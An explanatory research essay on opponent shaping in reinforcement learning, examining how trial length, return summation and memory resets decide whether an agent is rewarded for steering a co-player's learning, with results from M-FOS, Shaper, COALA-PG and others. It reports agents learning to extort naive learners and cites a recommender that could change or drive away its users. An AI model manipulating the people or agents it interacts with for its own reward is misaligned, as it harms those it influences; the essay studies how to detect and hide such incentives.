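# How meta-episode length decides whether an agent is trained to influence a co-player's learning

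## Agents that learn together, and the trial that spans their updates

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. When two agents train in the same environment, each learns from experience that includes the other's behaviour, so what one agent does now partly determines how the other will behave later. Acting to steer what another agent learns is called opponent shaping, or shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA; Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to the field with a learning rule that takes the other agent's next learning step into account.

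A co-player is another agent whose own learning algorithm keeps changing its parameters. Whether training rewards an agent for shaping a co-player's learning depends largely on how long the designer adds up the agent's rewards before using the total to update it. If the total ends before the co-player next learns, the agent earns nothing for its effect on that learning. If the total covers several of the co-player's updates, those effects can count toward the agent's reward. Researchers often call this longer period a meta-episode. We call it a trial and write E for its length in episodes.

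A policy is the rule that turns an agent's observations into probabilities of actions. An episode is one play of the game, usually many rounds long, after which the game restarts. The return is the sum of rewards over some stretch of play. Most algorithms weight that sum with a discount γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Many agents also have a memory, such as the context window of a language model or the hidden state of a recurrent network, which is a set of numbers passed from step to step. Parameters change only when the learning algorithm updates them, whereas the hidden state changes at every step, so an agent can behave quite differently late in a trial even if its parameters haven't changed.

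### The prisoner's dilemma and the naive learner

Most of the evidence comes from one small game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or defect, see what both did, and choose again. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, use these payoffs per round, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
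|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each payoff in the table is −3, plus 1 if the player defects, plus 2 if the other player cooperates. Defecting therefore gains a player one point whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and get −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated.

Repetition can change this, but only if the other player reciprocates. Suppose the co-player responds only to the agent's last move, and let Δ be how much more likely it is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. With later moves held fixed, cooperating once lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and adds an expected discounted payoff of 2γΔ from the next round, so the agent gains only when Δ is greater than 1/(2γ). Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so Δ is 1 and the agent gains from cooperating whenever γ is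 above 1/2.

A naive learner improves its own return each episode while treating everyone else as fixed. In the notation of Foerster and colleagues, player 1 with parameters θ¹ takes the step

$$\theta^1_{i+1} = \theta^1_i + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1_i, \theta^2_i),$$

where V¹ is its expected return and δ a step size. The other player's θ² enters as a constant.

Suppose two of these agents start with random policies. Some policies will reciprocate a little and some will do the reverse, so Δ averages zero and seldom clears the threshold, and both gradients point towards defection. As cooperation gets rarer, the agents have fewer chances to reciprocate it and gain little from doing so. Once both always defect, neither gains by changing alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game too, as Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent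 cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, even though a pair playing tit-for-tat is also in equilibrium and does strictly better. Naive pairs end up near −2 per round in the LOLA experiments, and in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) also saw two naive language-model agents settle into mutual defection.

The naive update has no term for how θ¹ affects the next change in θ². A player that reliably rewarded cooperation would shift the other player's next gradient step towards cooperating. A naive learner may influence its co-player this way by chance, but its objective gives it no credit for doing so.

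Papers use different payoffs for this game, so an average reward is meaningless unless the payoffs are stated with it. A score of 1 per round means mutual defection in the work of Garcia Segura and colleagues but mutual cooperation in that of Meulemans and colleagues. The payoffs Meulemans and colleagues use are those in the table above with 2 added to each, so their scores are easy to convert. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 to the player left cooperating, and no single shift or stretch maps these payoffs onto those in the table.

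### Two loops

The methods for rewarding influence over a learner come from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents that themselves learn or adapt. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent adapts to a task over several episodes, which together make up a trial. The outer loop uses the results of whole trials to adjust whatever governs that adaptation. They also observe that a whole trial can be treated as a single episode of a larger problem. This is probably the easiest way to think about shaping, as ordinary reinforcement learning on an episode long enough to include another agent's learning.

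In shaping, the inner loop contains a co-player's parameter updates. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) has perhaps the simplest version. A co-player starts from random parameters, plays the trained agent, takes a gradient step on its own return, and repeats. Meanwhile, the trained agent keeps its parameters fixed and adds up its returns. It then takes one step on the total, and a new co-player replaces the old one. Shaper, the method in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024), adds a hidden state that starts at zero in each trial and carries over from one episode to the next. The effect of this memory is a separate question from how many episodes' returns are summed.

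The drawing below shows five episodes under two settings. A lowercase u marks an update to the co-player's parameters, and a capital U marks an update to the trained agent's. The bars show which episodes are summed into one return.

```
E = 1
play            [ep 1]   [ep 2]   [ep 3]   [ep 4]   [ep 5]
co-player             u        u        u        u        u
trained agent         U        U        U        U        U
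summed return   |----|   |----|   |----|   |----|   |----|

E = 5
play            [ep 1]   [ep 2]   [ep 3]   [ep 4]   [ep 5]
co-player             u        u        u        u        u
trained agent                                             U
summed return   |----------------------------------------|
```

The co-player's row is identical in both cases. The co-player learns just as often and from the same kind of experience, and the trained agent affects that learning. With E = 1, each meta-episode ends before the co-player's update can affect any agent's reward. With E = 5, the agent's actions in episode 1 can raise or lower its reward in episodes 2 to 5, and the rewards from all five episodes count toward the same total.

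Garcia Segura and colleagues train with this second layout. Their episodes last 20 rounds, so the co-player updates after rounds 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, while the shaper (the agent whose return spans those updates) updates only after round 100. They correctly count five co-player updates per trial, but the fifth comes after the last reward, so only four can affect the shaper's return. In general, E − 1 updates can affect the return in a trial of E episodes. Each box in the drawing can also stand for a batch of parallel games, since co-players normally learn from more than one game at a time.

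When we say that the trained agent updates once per trial, we mean the parameters that the outer loop adjusts. In M-FOS, the method of Lu and colleagues, an outer policy picks a new inner policy after every episode, so play can change sharply within a trial while the outer parameters stay fixed. Lee and colleagues go further by having the agent's playing policy itself learn after each game and using the outer loop to train its learning rule.

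Some newer work drops the split between fast and slow learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train sequence models that adapt to an opponent within one episode, through memory alone, while their weights update slowly between episodes. The same agent can therefore be influenced through its fast learning and learn slowly to influence others. A boundary drawn at parameter updates does not account for the fast learning, which limits the conclusions that boundary can support.

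### The same trial under other names

Papers on this subject often use different terms for similar ideas. Besides the works already introduced, they include *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), which extends Shaper to games of three to five players, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), in which agents are trained to adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world.

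| Work | One play of the game | The run of plays (a trial here) | Number of plays (E here) | What T means there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | inner episode, or meta-step | meta-episode | T; 100 in matrix games | trial length |
| Khan and colleagues | episode | trial | E | number of trials |
| Souly and colleagues | episode | trial | E; 1,000 | number of trials |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | episode | trial | E; 5 | rounds per episode |
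| Meulemans and colleagues | inner episode | meta-trajectory; a parallel batch of them is a meta-episode | M | steps per inner episode |
| Balaguer and colleagues | inner-loop step | inner loop | T with subscript p; 50 in matrix games | with subscript m, number of outer updates |
| Lee and colleagues | match | lifetime | N; 100 | rounds per match |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | trial or lifetime | H | steps per episode |
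| Adaptive Agents Team | trial | episode | k; 1 to 6 | duration of one play |

The most confusing symbol is T, because papers use it to count different things. In M-FOS, T = 100 means that the co-player updates a hundred times within the trial. Weis and colleagues use T = 100 to mean a single episode of a hundred rounds, with no parameter updates during it.

The bottom row reverses the usual nesting of episodes within trials, as the Adaptive Agents Team note in a footnote. Their agent's memory survives "trial" boundaries and resets at "episode" boundaries. In the terms used here, memory survives from episode to episode and resets when the trial ends. Someone who copied their description into a shaping set-up without translating it would clear the memory after every episode instead of at the end of the trial.

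### Leaving the co-player's learning out, or putting it in

An objective is myopic when it gives no credit for effects beyond some boundary, so the term is imprecise until the boundary is specified. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) places it after a single action, training the agent only on the reward of its next action, which is equivalent to a discount of zero. Souly and colleagues call naive learners' updates myopic because they come at the end of single episodes. Lu and colleagues call LOLA myopic because it anticipates only the opponent's next few learning steps. Here the boundary is the co-player's next update. An agent with E = 1 is myopic in that sense but can still plan within the episode, for instance by punishing a defection in round 3 to get cooperation in round 4.

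A designer might want the co-player's learning left out of the agent's incentives, mostly because nobody asked the agent to change anyone. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing its users, or driving some of them away, until those who remain are easier to predict. Krueger et al. consider it intractable to write a reward that accounts for every such side effect, whereas hiding the incentive deals with a whole class of strategies without anyone having to list them. They also distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to keep those preferences fixed, and say that having no incentive is often better, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

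Setting E = 1 also removes useful influence. Two agents with E = 1 in the prisoner's dilemma are in the same position as the naive pair, and a longer trial is one known way to escape mutual defection. Balaguer and colleagues train agents specifically to influence how others learn. They have in mind institutions such as a tax system whose citizens adapt to it, and in one of their games the trained agent's reward is the welfare of the participants whose learning it steers. With a selfish reward, summing over a long trial can instead teach an agent to extort a naive co-player, so including the co-player's learning in the objective does not determine who benefits.

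"The agent has an incentive to influence the co-player" can mean several things, which Krueger and colleagues' terms distinguish. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, that learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour.

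In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent has an incentive to shape its co-player whenever making the co-player more cooperative later would raise the agent's own long-run score. Setting E = 1 is meant to hide this incentive from the agent, but does not remove it from the game. Setting E = 5 can reveal it, provided shaping raises the agent's total score within five episodes. The agent may still not learn to shape, because its network is too small, its training is too short, or another behaviour scores higher. Even when the incentive is hidden from the agent's own update, it can be revealed by an outer loop that selects among agents by their results over many updates. Krueger and colleagues worry mainly about this case. They call the number of inner learning steps per outer step the "interval", and it may act as a trial length even if the designer never set one.

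This makes behaviour a poor guide to incentives. An agent may leave its co-player alone because it failed to learn something its objective rewards, or it may influence its co-player for reasons unrelated to the length of the sum. Farquhar and colleagues state that myopic training removes the incentive but does not guarantee that the behaviour is absent, since a model can carry over habits from elsewhere in its training.

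## Where the return is cut

An agent trained with E = 1 gets no credit for shaping its co-player, and writing out its objective shows why. Let θ be the agent's parameters, φₑ the co-player's parameters during episode e, and R(θ, φₑ) the agent's expected return from that episode. The co-player's first parameters come from some distribution ρ. After each episode an update rule, which Khan and colleagues call G, turns the co-player's current parameters and the record of play τₑ into its next parameters. Over a trial, the agent's objective is

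$$J_E(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{E}R(\theta,\phi_e)\right],\qquad \phi_1\sim\rho,\qquad \phi_{e+1}=G(\phi_e,\tau_e).$$

The agent's parameters affect this sum in two ways. They appear in every R, because they determine how the agent plays. They also affect each τₑ and so, through G, which co-player the agent meets in every later episode.

With one episode, the sum has a single term, R(θ, φ₁), which does not depend on the co-player's update G. Replacing the naive learner with a co-player that never learns, or with one that gets worse after every episode, would leave J₁ unchanged for every θ. With two episodes, the second term is R(θ, G(φ₁, τ₁)), so the return the agent maximises depends on how the co-player learns.

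For example, suppose each episode has 20 rounds, the payoffs are those in the earlier table, and cooperating in two more rounds of episode 1 leads the co-player to cooperate 10 percentage points more often in episode 2. The agent loses 2 points in episode 1 by cooperating more. It earns 2 more points for each round in which the co-player cooperates instead of defecting, so it gains 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4 points in episode 2. The same behavior by both players therefore lowers J₁ by 2 and raises J₂ by 2.

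If G is differentiable, the gradient of the second episode's return has two parts:

$$\frac{dR(\theta,\phi_2)}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{\partial\phi_2}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial R}{\partial\phi_2}.$$

A naive learner would follow only the first part. The second part is the effect of the agent's behaviour on the co-player's new parameters, multiplied by the effect of those parameters on the agent's return. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses this form for shaping in general, where φ can be any internal state that the co-player updates, including its beliefs. A co-player that revises its beliefs every round does some of its learning within an episode, so the objective would still include that learning even if E = 1.

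The split has three parts if the agent also learns during the trial. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced Meta-MAPG, separates the effect of the agent's current policy, the effect on its own later learning, and the effect on its peers' learning. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) gives the same split for any finite chain of updates. Treating the other agents as fixed removes only the peer-learning part. Following these chains takes a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues report that Meta-MAPG scales to only 7 updates in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, compared with the 100 they use for M-FOS.

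The argument for E = 1 assumes that the agent's learning rule doesn't model the co-player's learning and that ρ doesn't depend on θ. LOLA doesn't meet the first condition. It evaluates a single episode's return at the parameters it predicts for the co-player after the co-player's next learning step, so it includes the shaping term without a long trial. The second condition fails if the same co-player carries over into the next trial, because its starting parameters then depend on what the agent did earlier. An ordinary gradient step still omits this dependence because it treats φ₁ as fixed, but a process that selects agents by their results over many trials would not.

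### The Shaper loop

Shaper's training loop shows where each of these events happens. This is the algorithm from Khan and colleagues in plain words, with their line numbers:

```
 1  for each trial
 2      trial return = 0                       <- return starts
 3      agent's hidden state = 0
 4      draw a new co-player from ρ
 5      for each of E episodes
 6          co-player's hidden state = 0
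 7          play one episode
 8          update the co-player               <- co-player learns
 9          keep the agent's hidden state
10          add episode return to trial return <- return accumulates
11      end of episodes
12      update the agent on the trial return   <- agent learns
13  end of trials
```

Lines 2 to 4 reset the return, the agent's memory and the co-player. Shaper resets all three at the same moment, but a designer could reset them at different times. Line 7 plays the episode and produces both players' returns. Line 8 then changes the co-player, which can't affect the return from the episode that just ended. On the next pass, line 7 uses the changed co-player, and line 10 adds the result to the same running total, so the agent is rewarded for its effect on the change made in line 8.

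To make the agent myopic, we would move lines 2 and 12 inside the inner loop, so that the total resets and the agent updates every episode. Line 8 stays where it is.

The published loop runs e from 0 to E, which read literally is E + 1 episodes, but the accompanying text says E. The M-FOS loop has the same discrepancy. The extra episode hardly matters in a trial of 100 episodes, but if a designer intends E = 1, it puts one co-player update inside the return instead of none.

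How often the agent updates and how many episodes its return covers are also separate settings, though Shaper changes them together. A policy-gradient agent could play five episodes, compute a separate return for each, and then make one update from all five. It would update as rarely as a shaper with E = 5 but still get no credit for shaping. Most reinforcement learning code stops adding later rewards to an action's return when it reaches an end-of-episode flag, usually called "done". Meulemans and colleagues restart the game and update their naive co-players after every episode, but they ignore the done flags when computing the learning-aware agent's gradient. If they had used the flags, each 20-episode trial would have supplied 20 separate one-episode returns. Checking whether a set-up rewards shaping therefore requires reading how the code computes returns, not just how often the agent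 updates.

### Credit for the rest of this episode and for later ones

Line 12 does not specify how to turn a trial's total into a parameter update. Khan and colleagues use evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of the agent and move the parameters towards the copies with higher totals. Policy-gradient methods instead raise the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it, so they need a rule for which later rewards to count.

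Meulemans and colleagues derive such a rule for an agent whose co-player learns from B parallel games, and call it COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). Their objective is the agent's total return over the trial, averaged over the B games. Write K for the number of rounds in an episode, l for a round counted from the start of the trial, and e(l) for the episode that contains it. Let h be everything the agent has observed so far in game b. The theorem is that the gradient equals

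$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{EK}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_l^{b}\mid h_l^{b})\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{l'=l}^{e(l)K}r_{l'}^{b}+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\;\sum_{l'=e(l)K+1}^{EK}r_{l'}^{b'}\right)\right].$$

The first sum inside the large brackets is the return from the rest of the current episode, in the game where the agent took the action. The second is the return from all later episodes, averaged over all B games.

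The two sums cover different games because an action can affect the other parallel games only after the co-player updates. The proof starts by crediting each action with every later reward in every game. Within an episode, an action in game 3 cannot change the rewards in game 7, so the terms for those rewards add noise to the gradient but average to zero, and the proof drops them. At the end of the episode, the co-player learns from all B games and uses its new parameters in all of them. An action in game 3 can then change later rewards in game 7, so the proof must keep those terms.

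When E = 1, the second sum starts at round K + 1, after the trial has finished, so it is empty. It is also empty for every action in the last episode of a longer trial.

Calling the second sum the credit for shaping is a slight simplification. Shaping through the co-player's updates needs the second sum, but that sum can also reward other behaviour. For example, an agent with memory might try something in episode 1 to find out how its co-player responds, then use that information in episode 2. The second sum would include credit for this even if the co-player never learned anything.

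The formula doesn't require the co-player's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. LOLA's later variants differentiate through the co-player's update, which requires a model of that update. COALA-PG needs only experience showing that some actions tend to precede better episodes. This makes the method more widely applicable, and it can also give an agent an incentive to influence a learner that its designers never modelled.

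### One action among B games

An update from a single game would be mostly noise, so in practice the co-player averages over a batch. In a batch of B games, an action in one game changes the co-player's update by only about 1/B as much as it would if the co-player learned from that game alone.

The total effect doesn't shrink with batch size, because the slightly changed co-player then plays in all B games. Suppose an action raises the agent's return by *a* in the rest of the current episode, and would raise its later return by *s* if the co-player learned from that game alone. With a batch of B games, later return rises by about *s*/B in each of the B games, for a total of about *s*. The correct ratio of immediate to later effects is therefore still *a* to *s*.

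An estimator can easily get this balance wrong. Meulemans and colleagues compare COALA-PG with two alternatives that do. The batch-unaware rule applies an ordinary policy gradient to each game separately. It credits an action only with later rewards in the same game, so it counts only one of the B small pieces, giving a balance of *a* to *s*/B. The M-FOS rule averages later rewards over all the games, which divides the total *s* by B, but it leaves the current episode's return undivided, so the balance is again *a* to *s*/B.

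| Rule | Divides the current episode's return by B? | Averages later return over all games? | Weight on shaping, relative to the correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | yes | yes | 1 |
| M-FOS | no | yes | about 1/B |
| Batch-unaware | no | no | about 1/B |

M-FOS overweights the present because its update rule lacks the factor 1/B on the current episode. The formulas in the paper's appendices show this, and its earlier discussion of the method agrees, but a sentence in the results section seems to say the opposite, describing M-FOS as weighing future returns disproportionately against current ones. Meulemans and colleagues also measured the current-episode and shaping parts of the gradient during training, using an enlarged sample of 2,048 co-players to reduce noise. The shaping part stayed in proportion under COALA-PG but was tiny compared with the current-episode part under the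 other two rules.

The agent also has to observe what the co-player is learning from, a separate problem from assigning credit. Each copy of a recurrent agent sees only its own game, while the co-player's update depends on all of them. Khan and colleagues tried averaging the agent's hidden state across the batch to give each copy some information about the others. In two matrix games with five seeds, the only benefit was faster convergence for M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that Shaper's longer memory already held enough information, and that the games in a batch may have been too alike for averaging to add much.

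A large batch does not protect against shaping. Each action influences the co-player less, but the agent uses the same policy in all B games, so the policy as a whole has as much influence as before. A large batch makes that influence harder for some training methods to detect, but a better estimator removes this difficulty.

### The comparison in the prisoner's dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues tested the three rules by training the same recurrent network with each on trials of 20 episodes, with 10 rounds per episode. Because B was 16, M-FOS and the batch-unaware rule gave shaping about a sixteenth of its proper weight. The naive co-players had the same architecture, but their memory covered only the current episode and they learned after each one. Training ran for 3,000 steps with 128 sampled co-players per step, or about 1.2 billion rounds of play. The researchers tuned each rule separately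 over three seeds, arrived at the same settings for all three rules, and then ran five new seeds. The comparison is fairly clean because the rules differed in little besides how they assigned credit.

Against only naive learners, agents trained with COALA-PG extorted their co-players and earned considerably more than agents trained with the other methods. M-FOS and the batch-unaware rule performed identically. Their agents defected from the first episode and never built up the cooperation that extortion depends on.

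A second experiment trained four learning-aware agents together, each meeting a naive learner three quarters of the time and another learning-aware agent otherwise. The COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with one another, while groups trained with either of the other rules ended up in mutual defection. An M-FOS agent could still learn to cooperate with a suitable partner. When one COALA-PG agent and one M-FOS agent trained together, also alongside naive learners, their average rewards were 0.850 and 0.853, compared with 1 for full mutual cooperation.

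All the agents in the first experiment had the same trial length and the same objective. With E = 20, shaping would have raised every agent's return, as COALA-PG's higher reward confirms, but the agents trained with the other two rules didn't learn to shape.

I would put more weight on the comparison between estimators than on the conclusion about M-FOS, because the M-FOS in these experiments differs slightly from the published method. Lu and colleagues don't explain in their paper how to handle the co-player's batch, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the rule from the released code and applied it to a single network. In the original, an outer policy reads the previous batch and sets a signal for the next episode. One choice of signal could change play in many games at once, and its effect on the co-player would then be less diluted. The prisoner's dilemma runs also all used B = 16,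 so the claim that the problem grows in proportion to B rests on the derivation. COALA-PG again outscored both baselines in CleanUp-lite, a small gridworld in which two players harvest apples and clean a river, with trials of 100 episodes and B = 32 against naive learners.

Lee and colleagues have since rebuilt COALA-PG from its description, because no code was released. The experiment with only naive learners reproduced well, with two runs returning 1.376 and 1.401 against a preset pass mark of 0.40. If these are averages per round in the original payoffs, both exceed the 1 that mutual cooperation yields, as we would expect from extortion. The mixed-group experiment did not reproduce. It scored 0.035 on a measure of recovery with a pass mark of 0.5, and a further attempt with the original number of optimiser steps also failed. The evidence that COALA-PG can learn to shape a naive learner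 is therefore now quite good, but the result about cooperation between learning-aware agents is still supported only by the original experiments.

The rebuilt COALA-PG agent also did poorly when the co-player changed. Lee and colleagues' tournament had 50 episodes of 20 rounds, and mutual cooperation gave each player 3 per round. Against a naive learner that follows exact gradients, COALA-PG earned 2.02 per round to the learner's 1.93. M-FOS, which unlike COALA-PG had trained against that kind of learner, earned 3.88 to the learner's 1.08. The objective contains the particular update rule that the agent meets in training, so learning to shape one update rule may help little in shaping another.

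### When training misses the incentive

M-FOS's success in that tournament fits its original results. In trials of 100 episodes, Lu and colleagues report −0.51 per round for M-FOS and −2.14 for the naive learner, with payoffs in which mutual cooperation gives −1. Lee and colleagues reran this with two seeds and got −0.476 and −0.474 for M-FOS. These results don't contradict the comparison above, because both experiments calculate expected returns exactly instead of sampling games, and each naive learner follows its own exact gradient. Without a shared batch of sampled games, the effect of a change in M-FOS's policy isn't diluted.

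The choice of optimiser gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the exact prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against naive learners with both a policy gradient and a genetic algorithm, and the policy gradient did better, scoring −0.51 against −0.745. Khan and colleagues found the reverse in a gridworld version of the game, where players gather coins that determine how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. The co-player in this version learns from sampled batches. M-FOS earned 15.49 per episode when trained with evolution strategies and 7.42 with a policy gradient, while two naive learners earned 5.56 each. Khan and colleagues attribute the advantage of evolution strategies to long time horizons. Batching may also contribute. Evolution strategies alter the agent's parameters once and keep them fixed for the whole trial, so all B games change together and the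 co-player's entire update responds. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to separate these explanations.

An agent can also fail to shape because it has no way to express the behaviour. Lee and colleagues trained a learning rule in Coin Game, where two players collect coins of their own or the other's colour. They trained it on the average return over 16 episodes, with a learning co-player in 40% of trials and a copy of itself in another 40%. The rule could only multiply an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1. Training settled on multipliers of 0.99 to 1.00, which amounts to ordinary learning with no shaping. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same method used a more flexible rule and learned to exploit naive learners.

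Some long trials contain no co-player updates. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners from their mixed group, the COALA-PG agents defected too, even though their trials still lasted 20 episodes. The remaining agents updated only between trials, so no agent's return spanned another's update. A designer who sees E = 20 in a configuration file therefore still needs to find out how many times the co-player updates during the 20 episodes the return covers.

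## Whether memory survives the co-player's update

A designer who has settled how many episodes' rewards to sum still has to settle what the agent remembers from one episode to the next. Shaper resets its return and its hidden state together, which makes the two look like one setting, but they do different jobs. The return determines which consequences of an action training rewards, and memory determines what information the agent can act on. Each combination of the two rewards something different:

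| | Memory cleared after every episode | Memory carried through the trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Return cut after every episode** | Good play within one episode, starting with no knowledge of the co-player | Good play within one episode, with a head start from what the agent saw of the co-player earlier |
| **Return summed over the trial** | One way of playing, repeated every episode, that pays off over the co-player's whole course of learning | Play that steers the co-player's learning and changes as the co-player changes |

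In the top right cell, the agent remembers the previous episode but is trained on single-episode returns. If the co-player has just learned to defect more often, the agent can defect from the first round instead of losing a few rounds finding out. Training rewards this because the benefit arrives within the episode, but it gives no credit for whatever the agent did earlier to make the co-player defect more or less.

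Such an agent can still learn what to remember. In a recurrent network, the gradient for an action in episode 2 can flow back through the hidden state to what the network stored in episode 1. Training then improves what the network stores, but the actions in episode 1 get no credit for the rewards in episode 2.

In the bottom left cell, the agent starts every episode from the same blank state, so it can play differently early and late in the trial only by responding to what happens within each episode. Its effect on the co-player's learning still counts towards its return.

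### History and context

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory. *History* is the record of observations, actions and rewards so far in the current episode. *Context* is the record of the trial, though here we use the word only for the trial's earlier episodes. Tit-for-tat needs one round of history and no context. Context shows how the co-player's play has shifted over several updates, which an agent could use to work out how fast the co-player learns or what it is trying to maximise. Khan and colleagues expect context to matter most when the co-player's way of learning changes during the trial, or when the agent has to infer it.

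The argument for memory is that a shaper's parameters stay fixed during a trial, so without memory its policy stays fixed too, and the co-player can learn the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, a memoryless agent would have to play all three moves equally often, because a co-player would learn to beat any other mixture.

This argument is convincing for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but much weaker for the prisoner's dilemma, because the co-player's best response there may be what the agent wants.

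### A fixed policy that shapes

The Good Shepherd has the clearest example of a trained agent that carries nothing over from earlier episodes. In matrix games, the agent's policy is five numbers: the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The game supplies the previous round's outcome, and the agent has no other history.

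An agent can steer a learner with five fixed numbers. Suppose it cooperates 60% of the time after the co-player cooperates and never after the co-player defects. With the payoffs in this report's first table, the co-player averages −1.8 per round if it always cooperates and −2 if it always defects, so a naive learner with a discount γ above about 0.83 does best by cooperating. The agent then averages −0.6 per round, which is more than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

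Training with E = 1 would erode this policy. Once the co-player cooperates whatever happens, the agent loses a point each time it cooperates and gains nothing in return before the episode ends, so its cooperation rate would drift from 60% towards zero. A return summed over episodes would also count what the agent loses when this drift makes the co-player stop cooperating in later episodes.

Balaguer and colleagues trained such policies on returns summed over 50 co-player learning steps, in 12 two-player games. They compared the trained policies with fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and constant defection and, in one set of runs, also with LOLA. Averaged over five seeds, the trained policy did clearly better than every alternative in the prisoner's dilemma and matched the best alternative in the other 11 games. The result was the same whether they differentiated through the co-player's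 entire learning process or used evolution strategies, which need no access to the co-player's internals.

Balaguer and colleagues also tried a memoryless policy on people. Four participants each put part of their money into a common pool, the pool grew by 60%, and a small neural network decided how to divide it. The network had been trained to maximise the average welfare of simulated participants over ten of their learning steps. It achieved higher welfare than four simpler rules, both in simulation and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. The human result is less secure because the researchers had to discard 39% of responses, which were random moves made in place of people who had dropped out. Still, the participants could remember earlier rounds and adjust to them, so the network could influence their learning without any memory of its own.

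### Where the other designs keep their context

M-FOS splits its memory between two networks when it plays Coin Game. The inner network chooses the moves, and Lu and colleagues reset its hidden state after every episode. The outer network reads the batch of play from the last episode and produces a vector, which the inner network receives as an extra input throughout the next one. This vector carries information between episodes despite the reset.

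Khan and colleagues describe M-FOS as having one episode of context, but its outer network is recurrent, so it can retain information from more than the last episode. In their own comparisons, they gave M-FOS all the earlier episodes in the trial.

In matrix games, M-FOS has no recurrent memory. Its outer network receives both players' current policy parameters and outputs the agent's next policy. The co-player's next update depends only on those parameters, so a record of past play would add nothing and a memory reset would have no effect. Against a naive learner, the outer network starts with a policy close to tit-for-tat. Once the co-player cooperates enough, the network alternates between an extortionate policy and plain defection.

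Shaper replaces the two networks with one, whose single hidden state holds both history and context.

*ShapeLLM*, the method of Garcia Segura and colleagues, trains a small language model and puts its memory in the prompt. The prompt contains the last round's joint action as history and a running count of each outcome in the trial as context, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", where the first letter is the shaper's move. The naive co-player's prompt contains only the last joint action. The researchers used counts instead of a transcript so that the prompt wouldn't grow with every round.

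The counts don't record the order of events, so the shaper can't tell from one prompt whether the co-player's defections came early or late in the trial. But the counts add up to roughly the number of rounds played, so they also work as a clock. With 20-round episodes, an agent could learn to cooperate until the total reaches 40 and defect from then on, without using any information about its particular co-player. An ablation that removes the counts removes both this clock and the record of the co-player's behaviour.

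| Design | History | Context | When context resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Shepherd, matrix games | last joint action | none | nothing to reset |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | inner network's hidden state | vector from a recurrent outer network | not between episodes |
| Shaper | hidden state | the same hidden state | between trials |
| ShapeLLM | last joint action, and the current episode's share of the counts | counts from earlier episodes | between trials |

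All four designs sum the return over the trial. None of them tests carried memory with a cut return.

### How much memory is worth

Khan and colleagues ran three of these designs against naive learners in five games. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses one if they differ. The gridworld prisoner's dilemma is the coin-gathering version described earlier, and gridworld matching pennies works the same way. These are the trained agent's own scores, per round in the first two rows and per episode in the rest:

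| Game | Naive pair | The Good Shepherd | M-FOS | Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Matching pennies | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Coin Game | 0.47 | 5.44 | 3.13 | 4.63 |
| Gridworld prisoner's dilemma | 5.56 | 16.16 | 15.49 | 22.44 |
| Gridworld matching pennies | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the memoryless policy gets a little over half of Shaper's improvement on the naive pair. In matching pennies it gets none, as expected from the rock-paper-scissors argument. Anything the co-player gains by learning in that game is the agent's loss, so an agent that never changes its play can at best hold the co-player to zero. To profit, the agent has to let the co-player learn a habit and then switch to play that beats it.

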